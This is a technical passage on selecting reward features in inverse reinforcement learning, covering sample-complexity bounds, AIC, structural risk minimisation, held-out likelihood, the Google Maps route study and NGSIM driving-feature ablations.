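The case of a single feature shows where the formula comes from. Let the feature's total over a trajectory have variance $\sigma^2$. The average total over $n$ demonstrations then differs from the true average by an error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Maximum entropy IRL chooses the weight that makes the model's average total match the demonstrated average, so this error leads to an error in the weight. A small increase in the weight moves the model's average total by $\sigma^2$ times as much, so the error in the weight has variance $(\sigma^2/n)/\sigma^4 = 1/(n\sigma^2)$.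 Near the best weight, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the squared error, which comes to $1/(2n)$ on average. Because the variance cancels, a distance feature adds the same expected loss whether it is measured in metres or kilometres, whereas an L1 penalty on its weight depends on the unit.

This large-sample argument is classical. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a finite-sample guarantee that, with high probability, the loss falls in proportion to $d/n$. In earlier guarantees for this kind of IRL, the loss fell only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it took four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

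Some older theory used the number of states instead of the number of features. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) gave every state its own reward and also had to estimate how the environment behaves. The number of samples that guarantees success in their analysis grows roughly as the square of the number of states, if the other quantities in the bound stay fixed. The number of states can be much larger than the number of features, as in a grid like Abbeel and Ng's, which has 16,384 states and 64 features.

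Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound showing that no estimation method can beat the $d/n$ rate, even when the true weights are already known to within a small neighbourhood. For any method and large enough $n$, some true weight vector in that neighbourhood produces a squared error of at least $cd/n$ with probability at least one half. The constant $c$ in their proof is only about 0.00014, so the bound confirms how the error grows with $d$ and shrinks with $n$ but gives little indication of its actual size.

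The guarantee assumes that the features and weights stay within fixed bounds, that the algorithm has a correct model of how the environment responds to actions, and that the trajectories are independent. The last condition is easy to violate. The 1,200 time steps of Abbeel and Ng's highway drive are one trajectory, and cutting a long drive into 100 pieces doesn't produce 100 independent trajectories.

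The large-sample formula also requires the best weights to lie strictly inside the allowed range, which can fail for a feature such as collisions. If the demonstrator never collides, a stronger collision penalty always makes the demonstrations slightly more probable, so the fitted weight ends up at the edge of the range.

### The curvature matrix

With several features, a matrix takes the place of the variance $\sigma^2$. This is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which records how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values in each direction. For maximum entropy IRL without chance events, it is the covariance of the feature totals under the model:

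$$H = \mathrm{Cov}_{\xi\sim P(\cdot\mid w)}\left[\phi(\xi)\right]$$

If demonstrations begin in different states, only the variation among trajectories from the same start counts.

If a combination of features has the same total on every trajectory from a given start, it has no variance, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. These combinations make up the null space of $H$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this null space is exactly the set of flat directions and that it does not depend on the weights. A designer can therefore look for flat directions before fitting, by simulating trajectories with arbitrary weights and checking which combinations of feature totals never vary among trajectories from the same start.

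The main theorem assumes no flat directions, but the proof still works if the algorithm ignores them and counts only the remaining directions. For example, the five road-position features in the highway simulator have one flat direction, so they count as only four features.

Nearly flat directions are harder to handle. In the example of the laptop and the person, suppose the totals of the two distance features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98. The curvature is then 1.98 for raising both weights together and 0.02 for raising one while lowering the other. With $n$ demonstrations, the standard error along a direction with curvature $h$ is $1/\sqrt{nh}$, so after 100 demonstrations it is 0.07 for the first direction and 0.71 for the second.

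The demonstrations give a good estimate of how much the person cares about the two distances together, but the estimate of the split between them is about ten times less certain. Even so, the error in each estimate adds the same 0.005 nats to the prediction loss. The large error in the split does little harm because trajectories that would reveal it are rare in this environment.

When curvature is low, the guarantee also requires more demonstrations before it applies. The minimum number is inversely proportional to the smallest curvature, so, other things being equal, a smallest curvature of 0.02 requires fifty times as many demonstrations as one of 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a version of the guarantee without this minimum, but its error bound has an extra factor that grows with the permitted size of the weights and features.

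### When a feature pays for itself

A designer who sees the training likelihood rise after adding a feature needs to know whether new demonstrations would become more probable too. Suppose that the feature improves the best achievable log-likelihood by $g$ nats per trajectory. Over $n$ new trajectories, the expected gain is $ng$ minus the price of estimating the weight, which is half a nat in total. On the training trajectories, the expected gain is $ng$ plus half a nat, because the fitted weight adapts to their accidents. The training gain is therefore too optimistic by one nat:

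$$\text{expected gain on } n \text{ new trajectories} \approx \text{gain on the } n \text{ training trajectories} - 1$$

So a feature is worth adding if it raises the total training log-likelihood by more than about one nat. This is the rule given by Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which statisticians usually write as $-2\ell + 2k$, where $\ell$ is the total training log-likelihood, $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, and lower is better. Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, derives AIC for statistical models in general and finds the same two halves. Under the Bayesian information criterion, an approximation to Bayesian evidence, the threshold is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$ nats per feature, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, or 2.3 nats for 100 demonstrations.

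Suppose a driving model with 10 features has an average negative log-likelihood of 3.00 nats on 100 training trajectories, and adding 10 more features lowers it to 2.93.

| | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on training trajectories | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| Correction, $d/n$ | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Expected loss on new trajectories | 3.10 | 3.13 |

The larger set gains 7 nats in total but needs 10, so the designer should keep the smaller one. If the same averages came from 1,000 trajectories, the total gain would be 70 nats. The expected loss would be 3.01 for the smaller set and 2.95 for the larger, so the larger set would be the better choice. The best number of features therefore depends on the number of demonstrations as well as the task. With more demonstrations, it becomes worthwhile to include features with smaller effects.

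In large samples, a useless feature passes the one-nat threshold about 16% of the time, because twice its training gain follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 2 with that probability. If a designer tests 20 useless features separately, about three will pass on average.

Akaike's rule also accounts only for fitting weights, not for searching through candidate features. Baimukashev and colleagues' reward for a simulated running robot had 12 terms. Fitting 12 weights to 100 demonstrations would carry an expected loss of 0.06 nats per trajectory if someone had fixed the list of terms beforehand, but the algorithm chose them from 1,139 candidates using the same demonstrations. That search further inflates the apparent fit, and a penalty based on only 12 weights doesn't correct for it.

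Flat directions don't increase the expected loss, because moving the weights along one changes neither the training fit nor the predictions for new data. Two feature sets can therefore have the same expected loss even if the demonstrations determine every weight in one set and leave three combinations of weights undetermined in the other.

Software that applies AIC usually counts every listed weight, including redundant ones. It would then delete one of the features that create the flat direction, because doing so reduces the penalty by one nat without lowering the likelihood. Deleting any of these features changes the score by the same amount, so the score can't determine which one to delete. On the highway, the software could delete any of the five road positions.

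For imitation, the number of features matters less directly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also bounds how much less reward the learned policy earns than the demonstrator, for any true reward in the class. The part of this bound that comes from limited data depends on the summed variance of the feature totals and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ten features that hardly vary can add less to this part than one that varies a lot. Another part comes from the randomness built into the learned policy, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

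### When the model is wrong

The count of one unit per feature assumes that the reward class contains the truth. In practice it almost never does. The price then depends on how the demonstrator's spread compares with the model's. With the model's noise scale set to 1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace $d$ with the effective dimension

$$d_* = \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_E H^{-1}\right)$$

where $\Sigma_E$ is the covariance of the feature totals across the demonstrations. With a single feature, this is simply the demonstrator's variance divided by the model's.

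Suppose half the demonstrations come from a cautious driver and half from a hurried one. The fitted model matches their average speed and may predict mostly trips at moderate speed. If the variance of the demonstrated totals is three times what the model predicts, the penalty for the speed feature is $3/(2n)$ instead of $1/(2n)$. The effective dimension can also be smaller than the number of features if the demonstrator is more consistent than the model predicts.

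Kitagawa measured the effect in a simple case outside IRL by fitting a normal distribution to data from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. The normal distribution has two parameters, so AIC corrects for 2 nats of bias, but with 100 observations the training log-likelihood was too high by 3.57 nats on average. With 1,600 observations, it was still too high by 3.50.

Takeuchi's information criterion corrects for this by estimating the effective dimension from the data, but in Kitagawa's test with 25 observations, the estimate averaged 2.59 when the actual gap was 3.87. The formula also divides by the curvature, so nearly flat directions make it unstable. *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2022) warns of large fluctuations when some eigenvalues of the Hessian (the curvatures along independent directions) are close to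 zero. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) addresses this in neural networks by ignoring eigenvalues below a chosen fraction of the largest. In IRL, that would remove the trade-off between the laptop and the person from the calculation without resolving it.

The plain count is often good enough anyway. *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014) argues that AIC can still pick good models when its penalty is biased, because a model class that fits worse loses some likelihood on every observation. The total loss grows with the amount of data, while the error in the penalty does not. This supports using the plain count when one feature set is clearly better than another, but not when they differ by only a few nats.

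A designer can also check whether the plain count is reasonable. *A misspecification test for logit based route choice models* (Mai, Frejinger and Bastin, 2015) applies a test by the econometrician Halbert White to models of how travellers choose routes, which have the same exponential form as maximum entropy IRL. White's test uses the fact that two ways of calculating the curvature of the log-likelihood agree if the model is correct. For maximum entropy IRL without chance events, the test compares the covariance of the feature totals in the demonstrations with their covariance in trajectories that the model generates. A large mismatch suggests that the one-nat rule penalizes each feature by the wrong amount, and probably that the reward class or the model of choice is wrong too.

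Chance events in the environment also add to the spread of the feature totals. A red light, for example, makes a trip longer whatever the driver prefers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mainly analyse min-max IRL, which chooses the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best possible score, where the score includes a bonus for random behaviour. This method is equivalent to maximum likelihood when the environment has no chance events. When it does have them, the extra spread raises the effective dimension of min-max IRL.

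With maximum likelihood, that spread doesn't raise the effective dimension, which stays at $d$ if the model is correct. But the loss may no longer be a bowl with one lowest region. In an example with two states, two actions and two steps, the loss is 1.29 at one pair of weights and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them. An algorithm that moves steadily downhill could get stuck on the wrong side of such a hump. It remains unknown whether any algorithm can achieve the lower effective dimension in random environments without an impractical amount of computation.

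### Structural risk minimisation

Qu and colleagues choose the reward class by structural risk minimisation, which doesn't use likelihood. They fit a reward in each candidate class, add a penalty for the richness of the class to the error of the fit, and keep the class with the lowest total.

Their measure of fit uses the fact that a small change to an optimal policy doesn't change its expected reward to first order. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the gradient of expected reward is therefore zero if the policy is optimal for the reward in question. Each demonstration gives a noisy estimate of this gradient:

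$$\hat g = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t} r(s_k,a_k)$$

The inner sum is the discounted reward that followed each action, and the term in front of it is the direction to move $\theta$ to make that action more probable. The empirical risk is the average size of $\hat g$ over the demonstrations, and the fit chooses the weights that minimise it. The designer must first choose a form for the demonstrator's policy and estimate its parameters from the data, but fitting the weights then doesn't require solving the planning problem again for every candidate reward. A reward of zero would always have a zero gradient, so Qu and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one.

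The penalty comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Give each demonstration a random label of +1 or −1, and find the reward function in the class whose values line up best with those labels. A rich class can line up well with almost any labels, so a good fit within it is weaker evidence. Qu and colleagues show that, for a weighted sum of features, this complexity at any one time step is at most

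$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_p \Phi_p$$

where $\Phi_p$ is the largest magnitude that feature $p$ reaches at that step in the demonstrations. They then add these bounds over time steps, with multipliers for how strongly the policy responds to its parameters. The penalty grows with each feature and shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, so the method tends to choose small classes when data are scarce and larger ones later. They also prove a bound on the true risk of the selected reward, which worsens only slowly with the number of candidate classes.

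Their test was a linear-quadratic control problem, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the reward penalises squares and products of the state variables and of the action variables. The demonstrations came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with 50 steps in each trajectory. The five candidate classes were nested:

| Class | Terms in the reward |
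|---|---|
| 1 | State and action variables |
| 2 | Class 1 plus second-order state terms |
| 3 | Class 2 plus second-order action terms |
| 4 | Class 3 plus third-order state terms |
| 5 | Class 4 plus third-order action terms |

The third class is the smallest that contains the true reward. With 1,000 trajectories, averaged over 50 trials, the empirical risk fell until the third class and then barely changed, while the penalty kept rising. Their sum was lowest at the third class. In individual trials, the method occasionally chose the first or second class instead.

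This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from only one simulated problem, and the list of candidates included the right answer. Qu and colleagues didn't compare the method's choices with those of AIC or held-out likelihood, or test the method on human demonstrations.

The penalty is also a loose upper bound. Since the weights must sum to one, adding an exact copy of an existing feature doesn't enlarge the class, but it increases the penalty as much as adding a new feature with the same maximum. Like an L1 penalty, this penalty also depends on each feature's units.

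The size of the penalty is also inconsistent within the paper. The general definition multiplies the complexity terms by $2L$, where $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the gradient. The formula for weighted sums, which the experiment used, multiplies them by $1/(2L)$, making the penalty $4L^2$ times smaller. The loss in the experiment was the length of the gradient vector, for which $L = 1$, so the penalty was a quarter of its defined size. Because the penalty falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the full penalty would be this small only with 16,000 trajectories instead of 1,000. The full penalty might have favoured a smaller class.

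The empirical risk averages the sizes of the individual gradients instead of measuring the size of their average. Because individual estimates are noisy, even the true reward has a positive risk, and a wrong reward with less noisy estimates could score better. Averaging the gradients first would fix this but make flat directions a bigger problem. For example, when all trajectories have the same length, a reward that puts all its weight on a constant feature has an expected gradient of zero, whatever the demonstrator did. Requiring the weights to sum to one excludes the zero reward but not this one.

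## What does the likelihood of held-out demonstrations reveal?

Akaike's rule and structural risk minimisation use the training data to estimate how well a fitted reward will predict new demonstrations. A designer with enough data can measure this directly by setting some demonstrations aside, fitting the weights to the rest, and calculating how probable the held-out demonstrations are under the fitted model. This score needs no penalty for the number of features, because a weight that fits accidents of the training data doesn't raise the score and usually lowers it.

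### Computing the score

The score is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of $m$ held-out trajectories:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln P(\xi_i\mid\hat w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\ln Z_i(\hat w)-\hat w\cdot\phi(\xi_i)\right]$$

The weights $\hat w$ come from the training set, and $Z_i$ sums over all trajectories with the same start and destination as $\xi_i$. In cross-validation, the designer splits the data into several parts, holds out each part in turn, and averages the scores.

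On a road map, an algorithm can find $\ln Z_i$ without listing the routes. Let $V(s)$ be the logarithm of the summed exponentiated rewards of all routes from $s$ to the destination. It is zero at the destination, and everywhere else

$$V(s)=\ln\sum_a \exp\left(r(s,a)+V(s_a)\right)$$

where $s_a$ is the place that turn $a$ leads to. Applying this equation repeatedly gives $V$ at every junction, and its value at the start of the trip is $\ln Z_i$. The probability of a single turn is $\exp(r(s,a)+V(s_a)-V(s))$, and multiplying these probabilities along a route gives the probability of the whole route. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* adds the condition that the sum must be finite. It isn't if driving round a loop costs so little that ever longer routes keep adding to the total.

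A single NLL is hard to interpret by itself. If drivers split evenly between two equally good routes, no model can average below $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however good its features are. In general, the expected NLL is the demonstrator's unpredictability plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analysed. This unpredictability is unknown, but it is the same for every feature set, so it cancels when two sets are compared on the same trajectories. It doesn't cancel across different test sets, because longer trips involve more decisions and usually have a higher NLL.

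The comparison also needs enough held-out data. If two feature sets differ by 0.03 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across trajectories, the designer needs about 400 independent test trajectories before the gap is twice its standard error. Trying many feature sets on the same held-out data also favours those that score well by chance, so the final score should come from a third set of trajectories not used in the choice.

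### What to hold out

*Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models that predict how small drones fly, states the general principle that the held-out unit should resemble what the model will later have to predict. In the audit, the models have to predict new flights, so holding out random windows of old flights may be misleading.

Holding out single time steps is the weakest test for most purposes. In Abbeel and Ng's highway drive, the time steps a tenth of a second before and after a randomly held-out one are usually in the training set, so the score mostly measures how well the model fills small gaps in a drive it was trained on. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes the same problem with overlapping segments of brain recordings, and recommends splitting by person, device or recording. A much better score when the data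 are split by row than by person can be a sign of this problem.

Such leaks can change which feature set wins, because they don't help every model equally. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) compared models' performance on counties they had seen in training and on new ones. Seeing the counties in training helped every type of model except logit. A large reward class may likewise have much more room than a small one to memorise particular drivers or streets. If the same drivers and streets are in both the training and held-out sets, the comparison favours the large class.

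Splitting by whole trajectory removes the overlap between neighbouring time steps, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* considers random splits of trips often inadequate too, because the same traveller, destination and nearby roads can still appear on both sides. For example, Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, gave each of 50 Shanghai taxi drivers a learned vector of personal features, trained on 80% of each driver's trips and tested on the rest. The average log probability of a test trip rose from −4.206 to −3.869, a gain of about 0.34 nats. This is a fair result for a service that will keep predicting routes for the same drivers. Holding out whole drivers would not have shown this gain, because a new driver has no learned vector.

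Holding out a whole town or region is a harder test because a learned preference, such as one for main roads, must predict routes on streets that were not used in the fit. Features that refer to a particular place are useless in this test. Splitting by date can reveal changes in habits or traffic, but the same roads appear in both the training and held-out data.

The split also determines how much evidence there is. If the question is about new drivers, ten thousand trips by 20 drivers provide only 20 independent observations, and a standard error that treats every trip as independent will be too small.

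### The noise level

Maximum entropy IRL can include a parameter $\beta$, the inverse of the noise scale, which multiplies the reward of every trajectory. The higher $\beta$ is, the more consistently people choose the better option. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard approaches to learning rewards from human feedback treat $\beta$ as fixed. Fixing $\beta$ does no harm if the fit can rescale the reward weights to compensate, but it matters when something limits their size, such as an L1 penalty, Qu and colleagues' rule that the weights sum to one, or an optimiser that stops near its starting point.

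Suppose there are two routes to work, and 80% of drivers take the faster one. One feature set includes travel time, and its fitted reward is one unit higher for the faster route. Another has no feature that distinguishes the routes, so its model gives each a probability of one half and scores 0.69. With $\beta$ at its best value, 1.39, the travel-time model gives the faster route a probability of 80% and scores 0.50. With $\beta$ set to 10, it still ranks the routes correctly, but it gives the slower one a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A fifth of drivers take that route, so the score rises to 2.00. Held-out likelihood would then be higher for the feature set that contains no information about the choice.

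In this example, overestimating $\beta$ is worse than underestimating it by the same factor. Doubling the best $\beta$ adds 0.11 nats to the score, while halving it adds 0.04. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a similar asymmetry for the learned reward, which is harmed most when the assumed $\beta$ is too high.

A simple precaution is to multiply each fitted reward by a single number, chosen on separate validation trajectories, before comparing the feature sets. This removes any overall error in the noise level without changing the ranking of routes. It can't correct a model whose predicted probabilities are too concentrated in one part of the map and too spread out in another.

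### Scores with an approximate normaliser

*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn et al., 2016) identifies estimating the normaliser as the main computational challenge in large or continuous problems. When a limited number of generated trajectories replaces the sum over all possible trajectories, as in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the likelihood measures how well the reward distinguishes the human's trajectory from those candidates.

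The number of candidates then affects the score. If the demonstrated trajectory is one of 100 candidates, a reward that treats them all alike scores $\ln 100$, or 4.61. With 50 candidates it scores 3.91. This gain of 0.69 nats comes entirely from having fewer candidates, and it is larger than many real differences between feature sets. A sampler that produces many absurd candidates also makes any sensible reward look good, because those candidates are easy to reject.

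Scores from different feature sets are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same candidate trajectories for each held-out trajectory. The raw scores don't meet this condition when the sampler follows the current reward, because the candidates then differ between feature sets. A designer can instead generate one common set of candidates for testing after all the fits are finished. This set has to include the demonstrated trajectory, because its "probability" can exceed one if it is missing from the denominator.

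Route-choice models that select from a short list have the opposite problem, since a route missing from the list has no probability. Zhao and Liang compared their model with two that choose among the five shortest routes, but couldn't compute a log probability for either because the list sometimes omitted real taxi routes. Replacing each real route with the most similar candidate would make a log probability computable, but for a different set of trips.

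Comparing feature sets on the same candidates is fair, but the approximation can still be poor, because a feature that has the same value for every candidate can't affect the score. A useful check is to add candidates until the ranking of the feature sets stops changing, provided the new candidates include behaviour that the old ones lacked.

### Four reward classes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) compared reward classes of very different sizes on real trips by people navigating with Google Maps. The road network had about 200 million states, one for each road segment. The training set had 110 million routes and the validation set had 10 million, from separate dates within a two-week period. The average driving route was 9.7 kilometres long and covered about 100 road segments.

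The split by date suits a company that wants to predict next week's trips on a map it already has. It also favours weights for particular roads, because the same roads, and probably many of the same commutes, appear in both the training and held-out data. No split of these data can remove a further problem, which is that everyone had navigation switched on and many were presumably following routes that Google had suggested. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* argues that routes selected by a platform need not reveal what the population prefers.

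The study compared four reward classes:

- The linear class is a weighted sum of road features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. With separate weights for each region, it has 3,900 parameters worldwide.
- The network class feeds the road features into a small neural network, with 144,000 parameters worldwide.
- The per-segment class has a separate weight for every road segment, 360 million in all, with an L1 penalty.
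- The combined class adds the network's reward to the per-segment weights.

The researchers' algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), reduces the computation needed for training. For a set number of steps, it treats the driver's choices as random, as in maximum entropy IRL, and then assumes the driver follows the best route. The results below are for driving in nine metropolitan areas, with 360,000 validation routes. A match means the model's best route was exactly the one driven. Overlap is the number of segments the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either.

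| Reward | NLL (lower is better) | Exact matches | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | – | 40.3% | 0.657 |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 0.682 |
| Linear | 3.93 | 45.5% | 0.697 |
| Network | 3.59 | 46.3% | 0.696 |
| Per-segment | 26.75 | 49.3% | 0.710 |
| Combined | 2.88 | 50.3% | 0.709 |

The per-segment class is last by a wide margin on likelihood but well ahead of the linear class on accuracy. Both rankings are too clear to be due to sampling error. With 360,000 routes, the standard error of a difference in accuracy is only about 0.1 percentage points if the trips are independent. The reversal also appears with maximum entropy IRL and Bayesian IRL in place of RHIP, and in separate data from mopeds and scooters.

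### Why the two scores disagree

An exact match depends only on which route has the highest reward, whereas likelihood depends on the probability the model gives to the route the driver took, including on the roughly half of trips where that was not the model's best route. A model can therefore match the driver's route more often and still have a very low likelihood if its probabilities are badly scaled.

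Barnes and colleagues don't explain the score of 26.75, but the noise level is a more likely cause than approximation error. The road features don't change from trip to trip, so a separate weight for each segment could in principle reproduce any reward in the linear class. The linear and network models started from the hand-tuned baseline and could rescale it by adjusting relatively few parameters. The per-segment weights started at zero, apparently as corrections to that baseline. Making drivers more or less predictable everywhere would have required moving millions of these weights, and each move would have increased the L1 penalty.

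The combined class supports this explanation. Adding a network that can rescale the reward everywhere cut the NLL from 26.75 to 2.88, but raised the share of exact matches by only one percentage point. If the per-segment weights had mostly described the wrong roads, accuracy should have been poor too.

The published figures don't show whether the per-segment model concentrated its probability on too few routes or spread it over too many. If it gave the routes it matched a probability close to 1, the other half of the trips must have averaged a negative log-likelihood of about 53 nats. If it spread its probability too widely, it may have covered hundreds of billions of routes, so that even a correctly predicted route was very improbable. Neither error changes which route has the highest reward. Rescaling the reward once and recomputing the likelihood would have shown how much of the gap came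 from the noise level.

The poor likelihood hardly matters for Google's purpose. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), a blog post from September 2023, explains that Google computes the reward of every road segment in advance and stores the results. When someone asks for directions, a fast search finds the route with the highest total reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change that route.

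A traffic planner who used the same model would need the probabilities. If 60% of drivers take the motorway and 40% take the ring road, a model that always predicts the motorway has the best possible accuracy, but a simulation based on it would leave the ring road empty. For this reason, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* recommends reporting held-out NLL and checking that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time.

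The final worldwide model used the combined class and matched 49.6% of driving routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline. Its NLL was 8.19, much worse than the 2.88 the same class achieved in the nine metropolitan areas. The two NLLs come from different trips and training settings, so the gap isn't evidence about the features.

### A gate in Nottingham

Each per-segment weight had an average of roughly 30 crossings as evidence, because each route crosses about 100 segments and there were just over three weights for every training route. That still seems like far too many weights by the one-nat rule, but the L1 penalty discourages corrections on roads with little evidence. The gain in accuracy on later dates shows that many of these weights captured something real about the roads, though not always a preference.

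In Nottingham, Google's map marked a convenient road as private property because it had a large gate. The routing system avoided the road and sent drivers on a longer, narrower detour, even though the gate was almost never closed and drivers regularly went through. The per-segment model learned a large positive weight for the gated segment, which cancelled the mistaken penalty and made the convenient route the best one.

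This weight improves prediction, so including it would rightly raise held-out likelihood or accuracy. But it reflects an error in the map, not a preference among Nottingham drivers for going through a gate. If someone later corrected the map but kept the weight, the model would make the road too attractive and might send drivers out of their way to use it.

Barnes and colleagues give two more examples. In Spokane, the map marked a segment blocked by flexible posts as open to cars, and the model learned a large negative weight for it. In Syracuse, the model learned a large weight for a road that closes only occasionally. The researchers found these places by looking for the largest per-segment weights in each region, so some of the model's largest weights corrected the data rather than expressing preferences. They don't report how much of the gain in accuracy came from such corrections.

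If a per-segment class predicts much better than a class built from general features, a designer can still use the largest of these weights to decide where to look for a missing feature or a mistake in the map. Correcting the map and refitting would then show how much of the advantage remains.

### Testing a regional model elsewhere

Barnes and colleagues also tested models trained in one of five regions (Barcelona, Enschede, Nottingham, Strasbourg and Syracuse) in each of the other four. The transferred model was less accurate than the locally trained one in 18 of the 20 pairings, and accuracy fell by about 2.5% on average across all 20. The largest drop was 9.1%, for the Barcelona model in Syracuse. Both gains were 0.4%.

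The researchers interpret the drops as a sign that preferences differ from place to place, but the drops are lopsided. The Syracuse model lost only 0.2% in Barcelona, which is hard to explain if drivers in the two places simply want different things. Barcelona's streets may have left some weights poorly determined, and those weights may matter more in Syracuse. Differences in map quality could have a similar effect. The test measured only accuracy, so it can't separate these explanations.

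Per-segment weights greatly improved accuracy under a split by date, but they would add nothing under a split by region, because a weight learned for a street in Barcelona doesn't apply to any street in Syracuse.

### Route-choice work since 2023

Google can't release the trips for privacy reasons, so outside researchers can't rescale the rewards or try another split. Later work has not settled on likelihood as the standard score. In *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026) trained a neural network to estimate how long each driver perceives each road segment to take, and predicted the route with the shortest perceived time. They deliberately avoided route probabilities, so the model doesn't produce a likelihood. On 131,792 trips in Seoul, split at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing,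 the predicted and real routes had an average overlap of 0.666.

The five rival models scored between 0.422 and 0.533, but the researchers had to score them differently. For models that choose among ten candidate routes, they averaged the overlap over all ten, weighted by probability, which penalizes a model that correctly spreads its probability over several routes. For two others, they took the best of 30 sampled routes, which favors those models. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the researchers reduced each model's probabilities to a single number.

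The comparisons within their own model are cleaner. Removing the information about a driver's past driving style lowered the overlap only from 0.666 to 0.660, while removing a penalty that kept perceived travel times close to measured ones lowered it to 0.505. On a subset of trips where drivers chose different routes between the same two points, removing driving style had a larger effect, lowering the overlap from 0.835 to 0.801, but removing the penalty lowered it to 0.531. Someone who changed the features and the penalty together could easily have credited the features with an improvement that came from the penalty.

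## What did driving and crowd-navigation studies find when they varied the features?

Kim and colleagues tested their own model by ablation, which means removing one component and refitting the model with everything else unchanged. Researchers who propose a new reward feature often test it the same way. In three such studies of highway driving, each new feature brought the predicted trajectories closer to the human ones. These results are fairly good evidence that the features help prediction, but much weaker evidence that drivers care about courtesy or predictability, because the features may improve the fit for other reasons.

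All three studies used data from the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) programme, which recorded the movements of vehicles on American highways with overhead cameras.

### Courtesy in lane changes

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, asked whether drivers who change lanes consider the trouble they cause to others. They worked with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and defined a courtesy cost as

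$$C_{\text{court}} = \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

Here $C_H$ is the other driver's cost given what the first driver does, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is that cost in some better case, for example if the first driver weren't there. Computing this feature requires a cost function for the other driver, so a mistake about that driver's preferences would distort the feature.

Sun and colleagues used 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, 100 for fitting and 53 for testing. The baseline features covered speed, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), steering rate, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars. Adding a courtesy feature lowered the training loss, but they treat this only as a sanity check because an extra weight can lower the loss anyway. On the test lane changes, the planner with this feature stayed closer to the human trajectories and left more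 room for the driver behind. They show these results in graphs and don't give a figure for the average improvement.

They do publish the weights, scaled so that the weight on distance to the target lane is 1:

| Feature | Without courtesy | With courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | – | 98,900 |

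The features have different units, so courtesy's large weight doesn't mean it dominates. But the ratio between two weights should stay about the same if both fits recover what drivers want. The speed weight is 36 times the jerk weight in the fit without courtesy, but when courtesy is added, the jerk weight is 342 times the speed weight. The ratio changes by a factor of about 12,000 on the same demonstrations.

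At least one of the two fits must therefore be badly wrong about how drivers trade speed against smoothness. Perhaps speed and smoothness vary together so closely in lane changes that the data hardly determine their relative weights, or the optimiser stopped at different points in the two fits. In both cases, the improved predictions don't make the individual weights trustworthy.

The way Sun and colleagues approximated the normaliser also limits what their fit can reveal. They replaced the cost near each demonstration with a quadratic function, which makes the sum over trajectories easy to calculate. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, used the same method and give the resulting log-likelihood:

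$$\ln P(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|-H| - \tfrac{d_u}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The vector $u$ lists the driver's $d_u$ control actions, $g$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to them, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is zero if the driver's trajectory is at a peak of the reward and negative otherwise. The second term grows as the peak gets sharper. The formula therefore compares the driver's trajectory only with slight variations on it.

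That matters for courtesy, which is easiest to see in a choice between two quite different manoeuvres. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, for example, a selfish car cut in front of another driver and a courteous one merged behind. The fit to human data never involves comparing two such options.

### Unpredictable neighbours

Samavi and colleagues tested whether drivers stay further away from cars that behave erratically. They ran a ready-made prediction model on each surrounding car and used its average error over the previous 0.2 seconds as a measure of unpredictability.

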